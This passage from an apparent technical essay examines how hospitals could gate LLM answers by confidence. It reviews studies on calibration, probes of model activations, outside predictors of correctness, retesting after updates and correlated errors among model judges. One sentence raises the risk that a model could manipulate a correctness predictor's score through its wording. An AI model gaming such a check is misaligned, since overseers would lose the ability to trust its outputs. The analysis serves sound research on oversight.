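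Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to say which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on this task did not reliably improve the confidence models stated for single answers, or vice versa, so the two seem to be separate skills. Training on both together raised AUROC in medicine to 0.79 and lowered ECE to 0.15. When the researchers trained the model to report how consistent its answers were, without looking up its real accuracy, AUROC was about the same, but ECE on the academic questions was 0.31 instead of 0.05. A developer who wants calibrated confidence therefore still needs answers that someone has checked.

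A system that acts over many steps is a harder case, because the operator wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to state at every step how likely the current attempt was to succeed, and scored each estimate against the eventual result. On recorded attempts by the untrained model, AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.68 for household chores described in text, from 0.58 to 0.72 for text adventure games and from 0.46 to 0.85 for online shopping.

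Much of that could come from the model lowering its confidence as the steps add up, since an attempt that is still going after many steps has probably gone wrong. Hathidara built a predictor that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output. It reached 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80, beating the trained confidence on the chores and the games. After he removed what those two features could explain, the trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, against roughly 0.5 for the untrained model. The training therefore added information beyond step count and length, but an operator would do well to try the simple predictor before paying for training.

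In further experiments, the agent learned while doing the household chores itself. Its ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and its AUROC over the first three steps rose by 0.05 to 0.10. Most of the gain came from recognising at the outset which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. A gate could use such a score to hand over difficult tasks before they start, as an assessor would, but the score would help less with stopping an attempt that has just gone wrong.

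The same training made token entropy a worse predictor of success. Beforehand, token entropy had predicted success better than stated confidence on all three kinds of task. Afterwards, its AUROC was 0.40 for the games and 0.43 for the shopping, so the model's token probabilities tended to be more concentrated on steps that led to failure. If an operator had switched to the newly trained model because its stated confidence was better, a gate that used token entropy would have done worse than chance on those two tasks.

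### What freezing and retesting a model can fix

The simplest protection is to freeze everything that affects the score, including the weights, prompt, sampling settings, recalibration curve and threshold. A hospital that rents its model depends on the supplier to keep the old version available and to announce changes. But a frozen model keeps errors that an update might have removed, and freezing doesn't protect against changes in the patients.

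When the hospital does want the new version, it has to retest. Rerunning test cases with known right answers, such as dose calculations, takes little work. Free-text advice takes more, because a doctor has to judge each new answer. The hospital can then refit the curve and choose a new threshold, which fully repairs a shift like the one from 700 to 850 passing answers. It might notice such a shift without checking any answers, because the escalation rate drops from 30% to 15% in the week of the update. But a steady escalation rate is weak evidence that the gate still works, since the gate could be passing the same number of answers with more of them wrong.

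Detecting a change in the order takes many more cases, because the number of wrong answers limits the precision. With an error rate of 5%, 1,000 checked cases contain only 50 wrong answers. A standard approximation then gives an AUROC of 0.80 a margin of about 0.05 either way, so a drop to 0.75 could go unnoticed. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 would take about 25,000 cases. High thresholds require still more checking. To show an error rate below 0.5%, the hospital must check about 600 new answers for each version and find no errors, or 7,200 answers a year with monthly updates.

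If the retest shows that the confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones less reliably than before, a new threshold won't fix the ranking, and the hospital will have to escalate more cases for each error it avoids. The hospital can keep the old version, switch to another score or ask for the confidence to be retrained, but retraining creates another version to test.

Premise 2 therefore supports controlling and testing changes to the model more strongly than it supports using an outside confidence source, because an outside predictor trained on the old version's record also goes out of date when the model changes. The case for using an outside source depends on whether it can rank the answers at least as well as the model's own confidence does.

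## Does a model know more about its own correctness than an outside predictor?

Suppose a doctor asks a model for the maximum daily doses of two uncommon drugs. The first dose appeared many times in the model's training data and the second hardly at all, so the model recalls one and guesses the other, but it writes both in the same confident sentence. An outside predictor has only two uncommon drugs and two plausible numbers to go on. If the model's activations differ between recall and guesswork, they contain information about its correctness that the outside predictor lacks. An abstention gate that ignores this information would probably treat both doses alike.

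According to premise 3, an outside predictor misses little of the information a model has about its own correctness. Testing this requires comparing how well a model predicts its own correctness with how well another system does.

### Models that judge themselves and each other

Xiao and colleagues made this comparison with Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open models with the same number of layers and hidden size. They trained each model on about 10,000 records of its own right and wrong answers to MMLU questions, and separately on the other model's records. They then tested the predictions on about 3,500 new questions. If a model has information about its own correctness that the other model lacks, it should predict its own results better than the other model can.

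In one condition, the predictor saw the question and the answer. It could check the answer against what it knew, so the stronger model had an advantage regardless of which model had written the answer. In the other condition, the predictor was an assessor and saw only the question. Knowing the right answer helps much less in that case, but a model's internal signal that it lacks the relevant fact should still help.

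Without being shown the answer, Qwen predicted Llama's correctness with 78.2% accuracy, and Llama predicted its own with 77.6%. These accuracies alone show very little because Llama was right on 78.3% of MMLU questions, so always predicting "right" would have done about as well. AUROC is more informative because this kind of guessing doesn't raise it.

| Predictor and the model it judges | AUROC without the answer | AUROC with the answer |
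|---|---|---|
| Qwen judging Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama judging Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen judging Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama judging Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Without the answer, Qwen predicted its own results better than Llama did, by 0.031, which could be a sign of private knowledge. But Llama did not predict its own results better than Qwen did. Averaging over both models cancels differences in their general ability and leaves an advantage of about 0.01 for self-prediction. The same calculation gives 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models. Xiao and colleagues report one of these pairings twice, with AUROCs of 0.719 and 0.730, so advantages this small may be noise.

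When shown the answer, Qwen judged the correctness of both models' answers better than Llama did, and it judged Llama's answers better than its own. One likely reason is that a model checks its answer against the same false information that produced it, which a second model may not have learned.

Training could have overwritten any private knowledge the models had, so Xiao and colleagues repeated the test with untrained P(True) scores from five smaller models. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five, but it judged its own answers least well, with an AUROC of 0.794 compared with at least 0.819 for the other models' answers. Gemma3-4B had an AUROC of 0.587 on its own answers, while Qwen3-8B had 0.822 on the same answers. Only Mistral-7B judged its own answers better than it judged the other models' answers, but all four other models judged Mistral's answers better than Mistral did.

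Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no private information about their own correctness, so they trained a single predictor on the records of many models.

### Questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of comparison can hide private knowledge. In their tests, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. If Gemma's activations indicate that Gemma will answer correctly, Llama will probably answer correctly too. An outside predictor built on Gemma can therefore predict Llama's correctness well without access to Llama's internals.

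The study trained probes to predict whether Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B would answer a question correctly. Each probe used either that model's own activations or another model's, taken at the end of the question, before the model had written an answer. Over all questions, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. On factual questions, Gemma's own activations gave an advantage of about 0.02 AUROC. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may simply represent questions better.

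Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations now gave the better prediction in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, but they gave no advantage on mathematics.

This test reused the probes trained on all questions, because training new ones on only the disputed questions would have made the comparison invalid. On those questions, Llama is wrong whenever Gemma is right, so a new probe on Gemma's activations could learn to predict whether Gemma is right and reverse that prediction to get the one for Llama.

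Keeping the old probes also has a drawback. Over all questions, the outside probe learned that Gemma's success is a good sign for Llama, which is always false on the disputed questions. The gap between the probes therefore reflects both the information Llama's activations add and the errors Gemma's activations cause. Some private knowledge must still exist, since Gemma's activations can mislead the probe this way only if they carry information specific to Gemma. But the size of the gap probably overstates what an operator would lose by using the outside probe. The lack of a gap on mathematics is more convincing, because the outside probe did as well there despite this disadvantage.

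Ashuach and colleagues put the factual advantage at about 5%, which is easy to misread. It is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC that the model's own activations close:

(AUROC from own activations − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC).

If the best outside AUROC is 0.50, closing 5% of the distance to 1.0 raises it to 0.525. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as an outside source, the gains for the three original models were between 0.015 and 0.034, averaged over layers. Working backwards from the reported percentages gives an AUROC of only about 0.50 to 0.58 on the disputed questions, even with the model's own activations. Gemma's AUROC on TriviaQA was about 0.75 over all questions but 0.53 on the disputed ones. A gate could do very little with such a score on the questions where private knowledge is supposed to help most.

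The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliably positive about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. This fits the idea that the signal comes from retrieving a memory, which one model may have and another may lack. But the probes kept between 54% and 75% of their performance above chance when the researchers replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, so they may largely be measuring how familiar the model is with the people and places in the question.

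Familiarity would help with the guessed dose in the opening example, but perhaps not with a wrong dose that the model learned from many sources. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's internal states look the same when it retrieves incorrect knowledge as when it retrieves correct knowledge.

It isn't clear how far the factual result extends to larger models. Qwen-3-32B showed significant advantages on TriviaQA (0.022) and HotpotQA (0.015), but not on Mintaka, the third factual set. When it was the outside source, only seven of the nine original advantages remained significant. These results suggest that private knowledge persists at 32 billion parameters without growing much. Frontier models may share more facts because their training data overlap, which would make outside prediction easier, or their remaining errors may be more peculiar to each model,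 which would make it harder.

### Hard questions and bad answers

A score can have a high AUROC even if it depends only on the problem and not on the particular answer. For example, a model might attempt two problems equally often and solve one in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. If every attempt at the first problem gets the same high score and every attempt at the second gets the same low score, the AUROC is 0.90, but the score can't distinguish right from wrong attempts at the same problem.

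Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, expresses this as

pooled AUROC = λ × (AUROC within problems) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC between problems),

where λ is the share of right–wrong pairs that come from the same problem. If an experiment has one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and no AUROC, however high, can show that the activations reveal how the attempt is going.

Bulut tested this on public data containing 256 attempts at each of 128 mathematics problems by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A probe on the activations at the first four tokens had an AUROC of 0.849 across problems, close to a published result of 0.84. Among attempts at the same problem, its AUROC was 0.496, no better than chance. In a much larger set of attempts by DeepSeek-R1, a predictor that used only the success rate of the other attempts at the same problem had an AUROC of 0.873.

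*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found something similar when comparing different questions. Activations predicted correctness at most about 3 percentage points more accurately than prompt features did, which was within the noise. The gain was larger, at 7.4 points, for predicting whether the model would refuse or make something up. The paper's explanation is that refusal is something the model itself is about to do, while correctness depends on how an answer relates to the world, a relation the model need not represent.

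*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) found that activations can also separate two answers to the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its layers four times for each token. It answered logic puzzles, and a probe read its activations over the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before it stated an answer. On 1,164 puzzles, token probabilities and facts about the puzzle, such as proof length, gave an AUROC of 0.681. Adding the activations raised it to 0.734, an increase of 0.053 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109).

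In 73 pairs of right and wrong answers to the same puzzle, the probe scored the right answer higher 74% of the time, compared with 52% for token probabilities and facts about the puzzle. So the activations contained information about the particular attempt that no measure of the puzzle's difficulty could provide.

But a simple classifier that counted words in the prompt and the same 48 tokens chose correctly in 75% of the pairs, so that information was not private. Much of the signal seems to come from wrong attempts reaching an answer sooner. The wrong answer came earlier than the right one in most pairs, and the probe chose correctly in 76% of those but did no better than chance on the rest (52%). Bulut's exceptions fit this explanation. A later check found a strong signal within three of 22 problems, and in two of those three, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the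 successful ones.

Kirin could not establish the result on GSM8K or with a related model. The probe chose correctly in 53% of pairs in the first case and 57% in the second, and both intervals included chance. The finding therefore shows only that the effect can occur, in one small model on one kind of puzzle. For an operator, it means the outside predictor should read the model's reasoning as well as the question. An assessor that reads only the question would miss the signs of a hurried attempt, and so would any predictor if the supplier hides the reasoning.

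### Having the information and reporting it

People who say a model "knows" when it is wrong may mean that the model contains this information, that a probe can read it, or that the model's stated confidence accurately reflects it. Each claim needs different evidence. A probe with a high AUROC shows that the information is present and readable, but not that the model uses it when stating its confidence. A gate that relies on stated confidence is justified only if that confidence accurately reflects the information.

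A model's internal states can predict whether its answer is correct much better than its stated confidence does. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, trained classifiers on the internal states of six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, always predicting the more common outcome was right 59.1% of the time. Asking the model for its confidence in its answer gave 59.9%, and a classifier on its intermediate layers gave 77.9%. Not every model shows this gap. Asking Llama 3 8B gave 78.9%, slightly better than the classifier's 78.2%. The comparison also favours the classifiers, because they learned from labelled answers and the prompted models did not.

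Llama3-70B shows a similar gap. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, its untrained P(True) had an AUROC of 0.584 on its own MMLU answers, and training on its own record raised this to 0.788. Some of the increase may come from information that was already in the model but did not affect its untrained "yes" or "no". The rest may come from new information, because the model also learned from the training records which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

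A model's report about itself may be accurate without drawing on information that only the model has. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan in which a model judged its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. When asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model usually reported a high temperature whatever the true setting was, and a different model that read the same text judged the temperature just as well. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel re-examined an experiment in which models seemed to predict labels derived from their own activations. Classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. When the researchers used labels that couldn't be inferred from the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label.

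Philosophers care whether such reports count as introspection. Singh and colleagues also require a model to represent its own states as states, which neither accurate reports nor private access would prove. An abstention gate doesn't need introspection in this sense. If stated confidence ranks answers well, an operator can use it wherever it comes from. But if it comes from cues in the text, an outside predictor can use the same cues, and the operator loses nothing by switching to that predictor.

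The best evidence that a model knows things about itself that outsiders don't concerns its behaviour rather than its correctness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Binder and colleagues, who trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and found that it did better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. The survey contrasts this with a study by Song and colleagues, who tested models' judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They found that a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

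Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted what it would say about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. They helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong.

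This is evidence of privileged access in frontier models, but it doesn't directly show that a model's confidence reflects privileged knowledge of whether its answers are correct. A model that has learned the wrong maximum dose could explain exactly how it uses that number, and the explanation would help anyone predict its next prescription, even though that prescription would be wrong.

### How much an outside gate gives up

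In tests on mathematics and logic, predictions of a model's correctness were almost as good without its activations, provided that the outside predictor read the model's reasoning. Other models can detect how difficult a problem is, and signs of a hurried attempt appeared in the text. None of the tests found a consistent advantage from activations that an outside reader could not match, though the models tested were small.

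On factual recall, a model's own activations predict its correctness at most slightly better than an outside predictor does. Across all questions, their advantage was about 0.02 in AUROC for Gemma and zero for the other two small models. If a hospital received 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, catching 40 of the errors would mean about 345 needless checks at an AUROC of 0.80 and about 381 at 0.78. This assumes that the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. At 5 per check, the extra checks would cost about 180 per 1,000 answers, less than the cost of two wrong doses.

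An outside predictor can also judge correctness better than the model itself, if it sees the answer and has better knowledge than the model that wrote it. About 217 in 1,000 of Llama's MMLU answers were wrong. Under the same assumption, catching 80% of those errors takes about 300 needless checks per 1,000 answers with Llama's trained self-judgement (AUROC 0.788), and about 170 with Qwen's judgement of Llama's answers (0.875). A hospital that already uses the strongest model available can't count on this improvement, because there may be no predictor with better knowledge.

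How much a hospital loses by relying on an outside predictor depends on its access to the model. If it runs an open model, it gives up the chance to use a probe on the activations, which may hold a little extra information about recall. If it rents a closed model, it can't read the activations anyway, so it loses only the part of that information that reaches the model's stated confidence. For the small models in these experiments, that part was often tiny.

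Premise 3 therefore holds fairly well for short factual questions, mathematics and logic. The evidence is much thinner for free-text medical advice, programming and tasks with many steps, where none of these experiments compared inside and outside predictors. For such tasks, a hospital would have to compare the two on its own checked cases. It would need to include enough unusual cases, because models are most likely to differ in which doses they have memorised when the drug is uncommon.

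## Independent predictors of correctness: how they are built, what they cost and where they fail

A hospital that decides not to rely on its model's own confidence needs another way to decide when the model should abstain. Premise 4 is that operators can build an outside predictor, keep it current and ensure that it fails on different cases from the model. The evidence on premise 3 doesn't settle whether they can, because a predictor can match a model's self-judgement on a benchmark and still cost too much to maintain, or do badly on patients unlike those in its training data.

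### From graded answers to a gate

Building a predictor starts with tasks that have known answers and resemble the ones the model will face. These tasks should not be in the model's training data, because memorised answers would make it look more accurate than it would be on new tasks. Xiao and colleagues used questions from MMLU but had each model write free-form answers, which averaged about 200 tokens. A separate model then used the answer key to grade each answer as right or wrong.

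Each graded answer becomes a training example containing the yes-or-no prompt used for P(True), the name of the model and the true grade. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on about 10,000 of these examples, 70% of the records. The score is still the probability of "yes".

About 700 records (5%) were set aside for recalibration and about 3,500 (25%) for testing. When the records cover several models, all records for the same question have to go in the same set. Otherwise a question could appear in training with Llama's answer and in testing with Gemma's, and the predictor could do well just by memorizing the right option.

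The operator then chooses a threshold, as for any other score, and tests it on fresh cases.

### Predicting success from the question alone

An assessor is built in the same way, but its training examples leave out the answer. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) turned the text of each question into a list of numbers and trained simple classifiers to predict whether a given model would get it right. They used four ways of encoding the text and three classifiers for each of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, which made 492 model-assessor pairs.

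They score the model and its assessor together, because an assessor judged on accuracy alone could get a perfect score by predicting that a model that always fails will fail. Their main measure is the largest share of questions a gate can accept while keeping errors below a chosen limit.

Suppose one model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, but its assessor's scores are uninformative. At an error limit of 5%, the gate can't accept any answers, because any selection will contain about 10% errors. Another model answers only 70 correctly, but its assessor selects 60 answers, of which 2 are wrong. The gate can accept all 60, so at this limit the less accurate model is more useful.

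Most assessors ranked questions slightly better or worse than chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, catching 40 of them at that AUROC would also mean checking about 510 correct answers, again assuming bell curves of equal width. When Pacchiardi and colleagues set the error limit below 5%, the share of questions a gate could accept fell to nearly zero for every assessor. Part of the reason is that even the best model, a version of GPT-4o, answered only 75% of the questions correctly.

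Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the biggest mistakes of one of the best assessors, which predicted whether GPT-4o would answer correctly. Among the questions GPT-4o got wrong, those the assessor had rated safest were short, and many seemed straightforward. The correct answers it had rated least likely were to very long questions, many of them about law or engineering. They attribute these failures to GPT-4o, since the assessor's estimates were reasonable. But a question about the maximum dose of an uncommon drug is also short and looks straightforward, so a gate using this assessor might well let a wrong answer through.

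Rating what a question demands may work better than encoding its wording. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of a field and understanding other people's beliefs. A language model uses the rubrics to rate each question from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above. The assessor then predicts success from these ratings and from how hard the answer is to guess. For example, a model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales will probably fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its ability on the second scale is below the demand.

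Ratings like these also give the operator a reason for each escalation, which an encoder's list of numbers does not. Zhou and colleagues report better predictions from ratings than from assessors based on encoded text or fine-tuning, especially on new tasks. But a language model produces the ratings, and it might underrate the knowledge a question needs if the drug rarely appeared in its training data.

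### Predictors that also read the answer

Xiao and colleagues built their most successful predictor by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on about 10,000 graded answers from each of eight models. The predictor reads an answer to estimate whether it is correct. Its average AUROC on MMLU across the eight models was 0.866, compared with 0.825 for predictors trained on a single model's answers.

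The table compares it with three models' own untrained P(True) scores on MMLU. Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B were not among the eight.

| Model being judged | AUROC, own P(True) | AUROC, multi-model predictor | ECE, own P(True) | ECE, multi-model predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.029 |

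Xiao and colleagues report that, at an error limit of 5%, Llama3-70B has 30.0% more coverage with the predictor than with its own token-based confidence, and 10.8% more than with a predictor trained on Llama's record alone. These are probably percentage points, in which case the system could answer about 300 more of every 1,000 questions than it could using its own confidence. A hospital would need a much stricter limit than 5%, and the gain at that limit could be quite different.

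The gain for Qwen3-32B is small. Its own P(True) already ranks answers almost as well as the predictor does, and recalibration could remove most of the remaining difference in ECE. An operator should therefore measure the model's own confidence before building a predictor.

Stated confidence also did worse than the predictor. On answers by Gemma 3 27B, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.738 for a stated percentage and 0.707 for P(True). On answers by Llama 3.1 8B, the predictor had 0.890, compared with about 0.81 for both untrained scores. But these untrained scores may come from Qwen3-8B rather than from the models being judged. In another comparison in the study, Llama's own P(True) had an AUROC of 0.717 on its answers, while Qwen3-8B's P(True) had 0.819 on the same model's answers. If the untrained scores do come from Qwen3-8B, the comparison shows the benefit of training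 on graded records, and the predictor's advantage over Llama's own confidence is larger than it appears.

### Grading, delay and upkeep

Grading is probably the largest cost. With an answer key, a program or a model can grade 10,000 answers cheaply. If a pharmacist has to spend five minutes reading each one, grading takes 833 hours, or about five months of full-time work, for just one model on one set of questions.

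The operator might save this time by having a second language model grade without an answer key. This is risky because the second model will tend to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. The predictor would then learn to treat those errors as correct, and a test graded the same way would not reveal the problem.

The multi-model predictor adds only about an eighth of a second per answer, because it reads the text once and generates no text. An operator who cannot train a predictor could instead show a larger model the five most similar past cases with their grades and ask for its confidence. For Qwen3-32B judging Gemma's answers, this raised AUROC from 0.725 to 0.796, still below the trained predictor's 0.865, and took 2.6 seconds per answer. Qwen3-8B gained nothing from the extra examples.

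A predictor can be simpler than a language model. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on eleven features of Qwen3-8B's written reasoning on hard mathematics problems. The features included sentence length and how often the model checked or abandoned a step. The classifier's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.81 for a probe on the model's activations.

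The predictor is harder to maintain once the gate is in use, because people then see only the escalated cases. If it were retrained on those, it would learn nothing about the wrong answers that the gate accepted. The hospital can fix this by having a pharmacist check a random sample of accepted orders, but the sample will reveal errors slowly. If the gate accepts 1,000 orders a week and the pharmacist checks 20 of them, then even after the error rate among accepted orders has risen to 1%, she will find only one error every five weeks on average.

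### How many error-free cases a gate needs

To claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 accepted orders are wrong, the hospital needs about 3,000 accepted cases without an error, by the 3/n rule. If the error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in that many cases would be about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). With one error, the hospital needs about 4,750 cases, and with two about 6,300.

If the gate escalates 30% of orders, the hospital must run about 4,300 through it to get 3,000 that pass. Those orders must also resemble future ones and be reasonably independent of each other. Three thousand orders for forty common drugs are weak evidence about an uncommon drug.

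A good gate can easily fail this test. If its true error rate is 1 in 2,000, half the permitted rate, it has a 22% chance of handling 3,000 cases without an error. Giving it an 80% chance of passing would take about 19,400 accepted cases, with up to 12 errors allowed. Grading must also be very accurate, because a grader who marks one right answer in 500 as wrong would add about six false errors to a test of 3,000. The gate would then fail even if every order were correct.

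This arithmetic does not depend on the confidence source, because the claim concerns the orders that get through. If the hospital used the model's own confidence, it would still need the 3,000 test cases, but not the 10,000 training examples.

A gate can also do well on average and still miss most errors of one kind. Subhnil and colleagues sorted Qwen3-8B's wrong attempts by continuing each from several points and measuring how often the model still reached the right answer. In one group, the model could recover before a particular step, usually a late one, but almost never after it. In another, it could still recover from every point tested. Their probe was well calibrated overall, but at a cutoff of 0.5 it passed 81% of the first group and 47% of the second.

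Calibration did not reveal this because most attempts were correct. A dose calculation that is correct until one wrong conversion may be an error of the first kind. The hospital should therefore count misses separately for each type of error it cares about, which requires a separate set of wrong answers for each type.

### Unfamiliar tasks

A predictor learns from a particular set of tasks and may do worse on others. When Pacchiardi and colleagues trained assessors on MMLU-Pro and tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, gates could accept a smaller share of questions at each error limit, and calibration worsened most. The best pairs on one benchmark were not the best on the other, so an operator could not have used the MMLU-Pro results to choose well for BIG-Bench Hard.

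The multi-model predictor transferred better to a new dataset. Xiao and colleagues trained it on MMLU and tested it on TriviaQA, where its AUROC was 0.896, compared with 0.895 for a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself. But its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023, so a threshold computed from L and d would have been unreliable. Recalibrating with 5% of the TriviaQA records, about 700 answers, reduced the ECE to 0.031. A pharmacist who spent five minutes on each answer could grade 700 in about 58 hours.

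This is encouraging, but both benchmarks mostly test general knowledge. The repair works only if the ranking holds on new data, and in programming it sometimes does not. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, had two models write programs and then label each one correct or incorrect. They trained probes to predict whether those labels were right, using either LiveCodeBench, which has algorithmic puzzles, or BigCodeBench, which has practical tasks that use software libraries.

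On LiveCodeBench, Campos and colleagues' probe for the model gpt-oss-20b had an AUROC of 0.829 when trained on that benchmark and 0.476 when trained on BigCodeBench. The model's own confidence in its verdict had an AUROC of about 0.55 in both cases. For Qwen3-Coder-30B, the probe's AUROC was 0.699 with training on LiveCodeBench and 0.516 without it, while the AUROC of the model's own confidence stayed at 0.67. Both probes therefore did better than the model's own confidence on familiar tasks but worse on unfamiliar ones.

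All the predictors in that study used the judged model's activations or output probabilities, so none was fully independent of the model. Their failure is still relevant to predictors outside the model, because both kinds learn a relationship between some input and past correctness, and that relationship can change with the task. A model's untrained confidence doesn't depend on such a learned relationship, though it was already a weak signal.

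Changing the programming language hurt the probe less. For Qwen3-Coder, the probe's average AUROC fell from 0.761 to 0.668, still above the 0.643 for the model's own confidence. Restricting the probe to a small part of the activations that controls the verdict kept its AUROC at 0.728, but this did not consistently help with gpt-oss-20b.

Predictors of whether the program itself was correct also transferred better between benchmarks, largely because they identified problems the model tends to fail. When Campos and colleagues compared programs written for the same problem in a new language, AUROC was only 0.58 to 0.64. A hospital could use such a score to escalate difficult requests, but the score would be poor at finding one faulty order among many similar ones.

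### When the model changes

After a model is updated, a predictor of its correctness can still reflect the old version. Suppose a model in March is right on 98% of orders for a group of drugs, and the assessor scores those orders at 0.98. After an update in April, the model is right on only 85%. The assessor's input has not changed, so it still gives a score of 0.98 and the gate sends every order. The average loss per order rises from 2 to 15, compared with a loss of 5 for a check. The model's own confidence might have fallen with its accuracy.

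A predictor that reads the answer has some protection when the model is updated, because the wrong doses now appear in its input. None of these studies tests a predictor before and after an update, but the results on unfamiliar models are a reasonable substitute. The multi-model predictor, trained without records from Phi-3-mini, had an AUROC of 0.876 on that model's answers, higher than the 0.853 of a predictor trained on Phi's own record.

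One reason is that the predictor makes little use of the model's identity. When Xiao and colleagues removed the model's name from a version whose only other inputs were the question and the chosen option, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of the ranking seems to come from the predictor's own ability to identify right answers.

The full version also uses the answer's wording, which a model update could change. If the old model hedged when it was guessing, the predictor may have learned to give lower scores to hedged answers. If the updated model writes every guess in a confident tone, the predictor would score those guesses too high. A related risk is that a model could manipulate the score through what it writes, which is partly why Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude the model's output from their assessors.

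### Errors that the predictor and the model share

A predictor that relies on its own knowledge will tend to miss errors that it would have made itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

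More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. But models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make good models seem to share errors. Tempting wrong answers are still a danger for a gate, because the model may give one and the predictor may then accept it.

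Kim and colleagues also used strong models to grade weaker ones without an answer key. The graders consistently overestimated the weaker models' accuracy because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. This is evidence against letting a second model grade the training records.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how much information a panel of models provides when its members share errors. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer for each pair was the majority view of 100 people.

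For each judge, Kohli recorded 1 for every wrong answer and 0 for every right one, and then computed the correlation between each pair of judges. The average was 0.391. If every judge's errors have variance v and every pair has correlation φ, the average error of k judges has variance

v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

The average error of n independent judges has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

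n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, about 2.6 here, so a panel of judges with the same correlation could not match three independent judges, however large it was.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. In a simulation with independent judges of the same quality, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, while fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

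Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which people disagree, so some of these errors are defensible readings. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number of judges was still only 2.67. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports that newer models share even more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. They averaged 92% accuracy, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. The correlation estimate is rough (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68) because each model made only about 32 errors. Errors were about as similar between frontier models from different companies as between models from the same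 company.

The correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07. This suggests using a weaker model as the checker, but a weaker model also makes more mistakes of its own. The covariance term in the joint miss rate can be rewritten to show the trade-off. If two models have error rates m₁ and m₂ and correlation φ, both are wrong in a share of cases equal to

m₁m₂ + φ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

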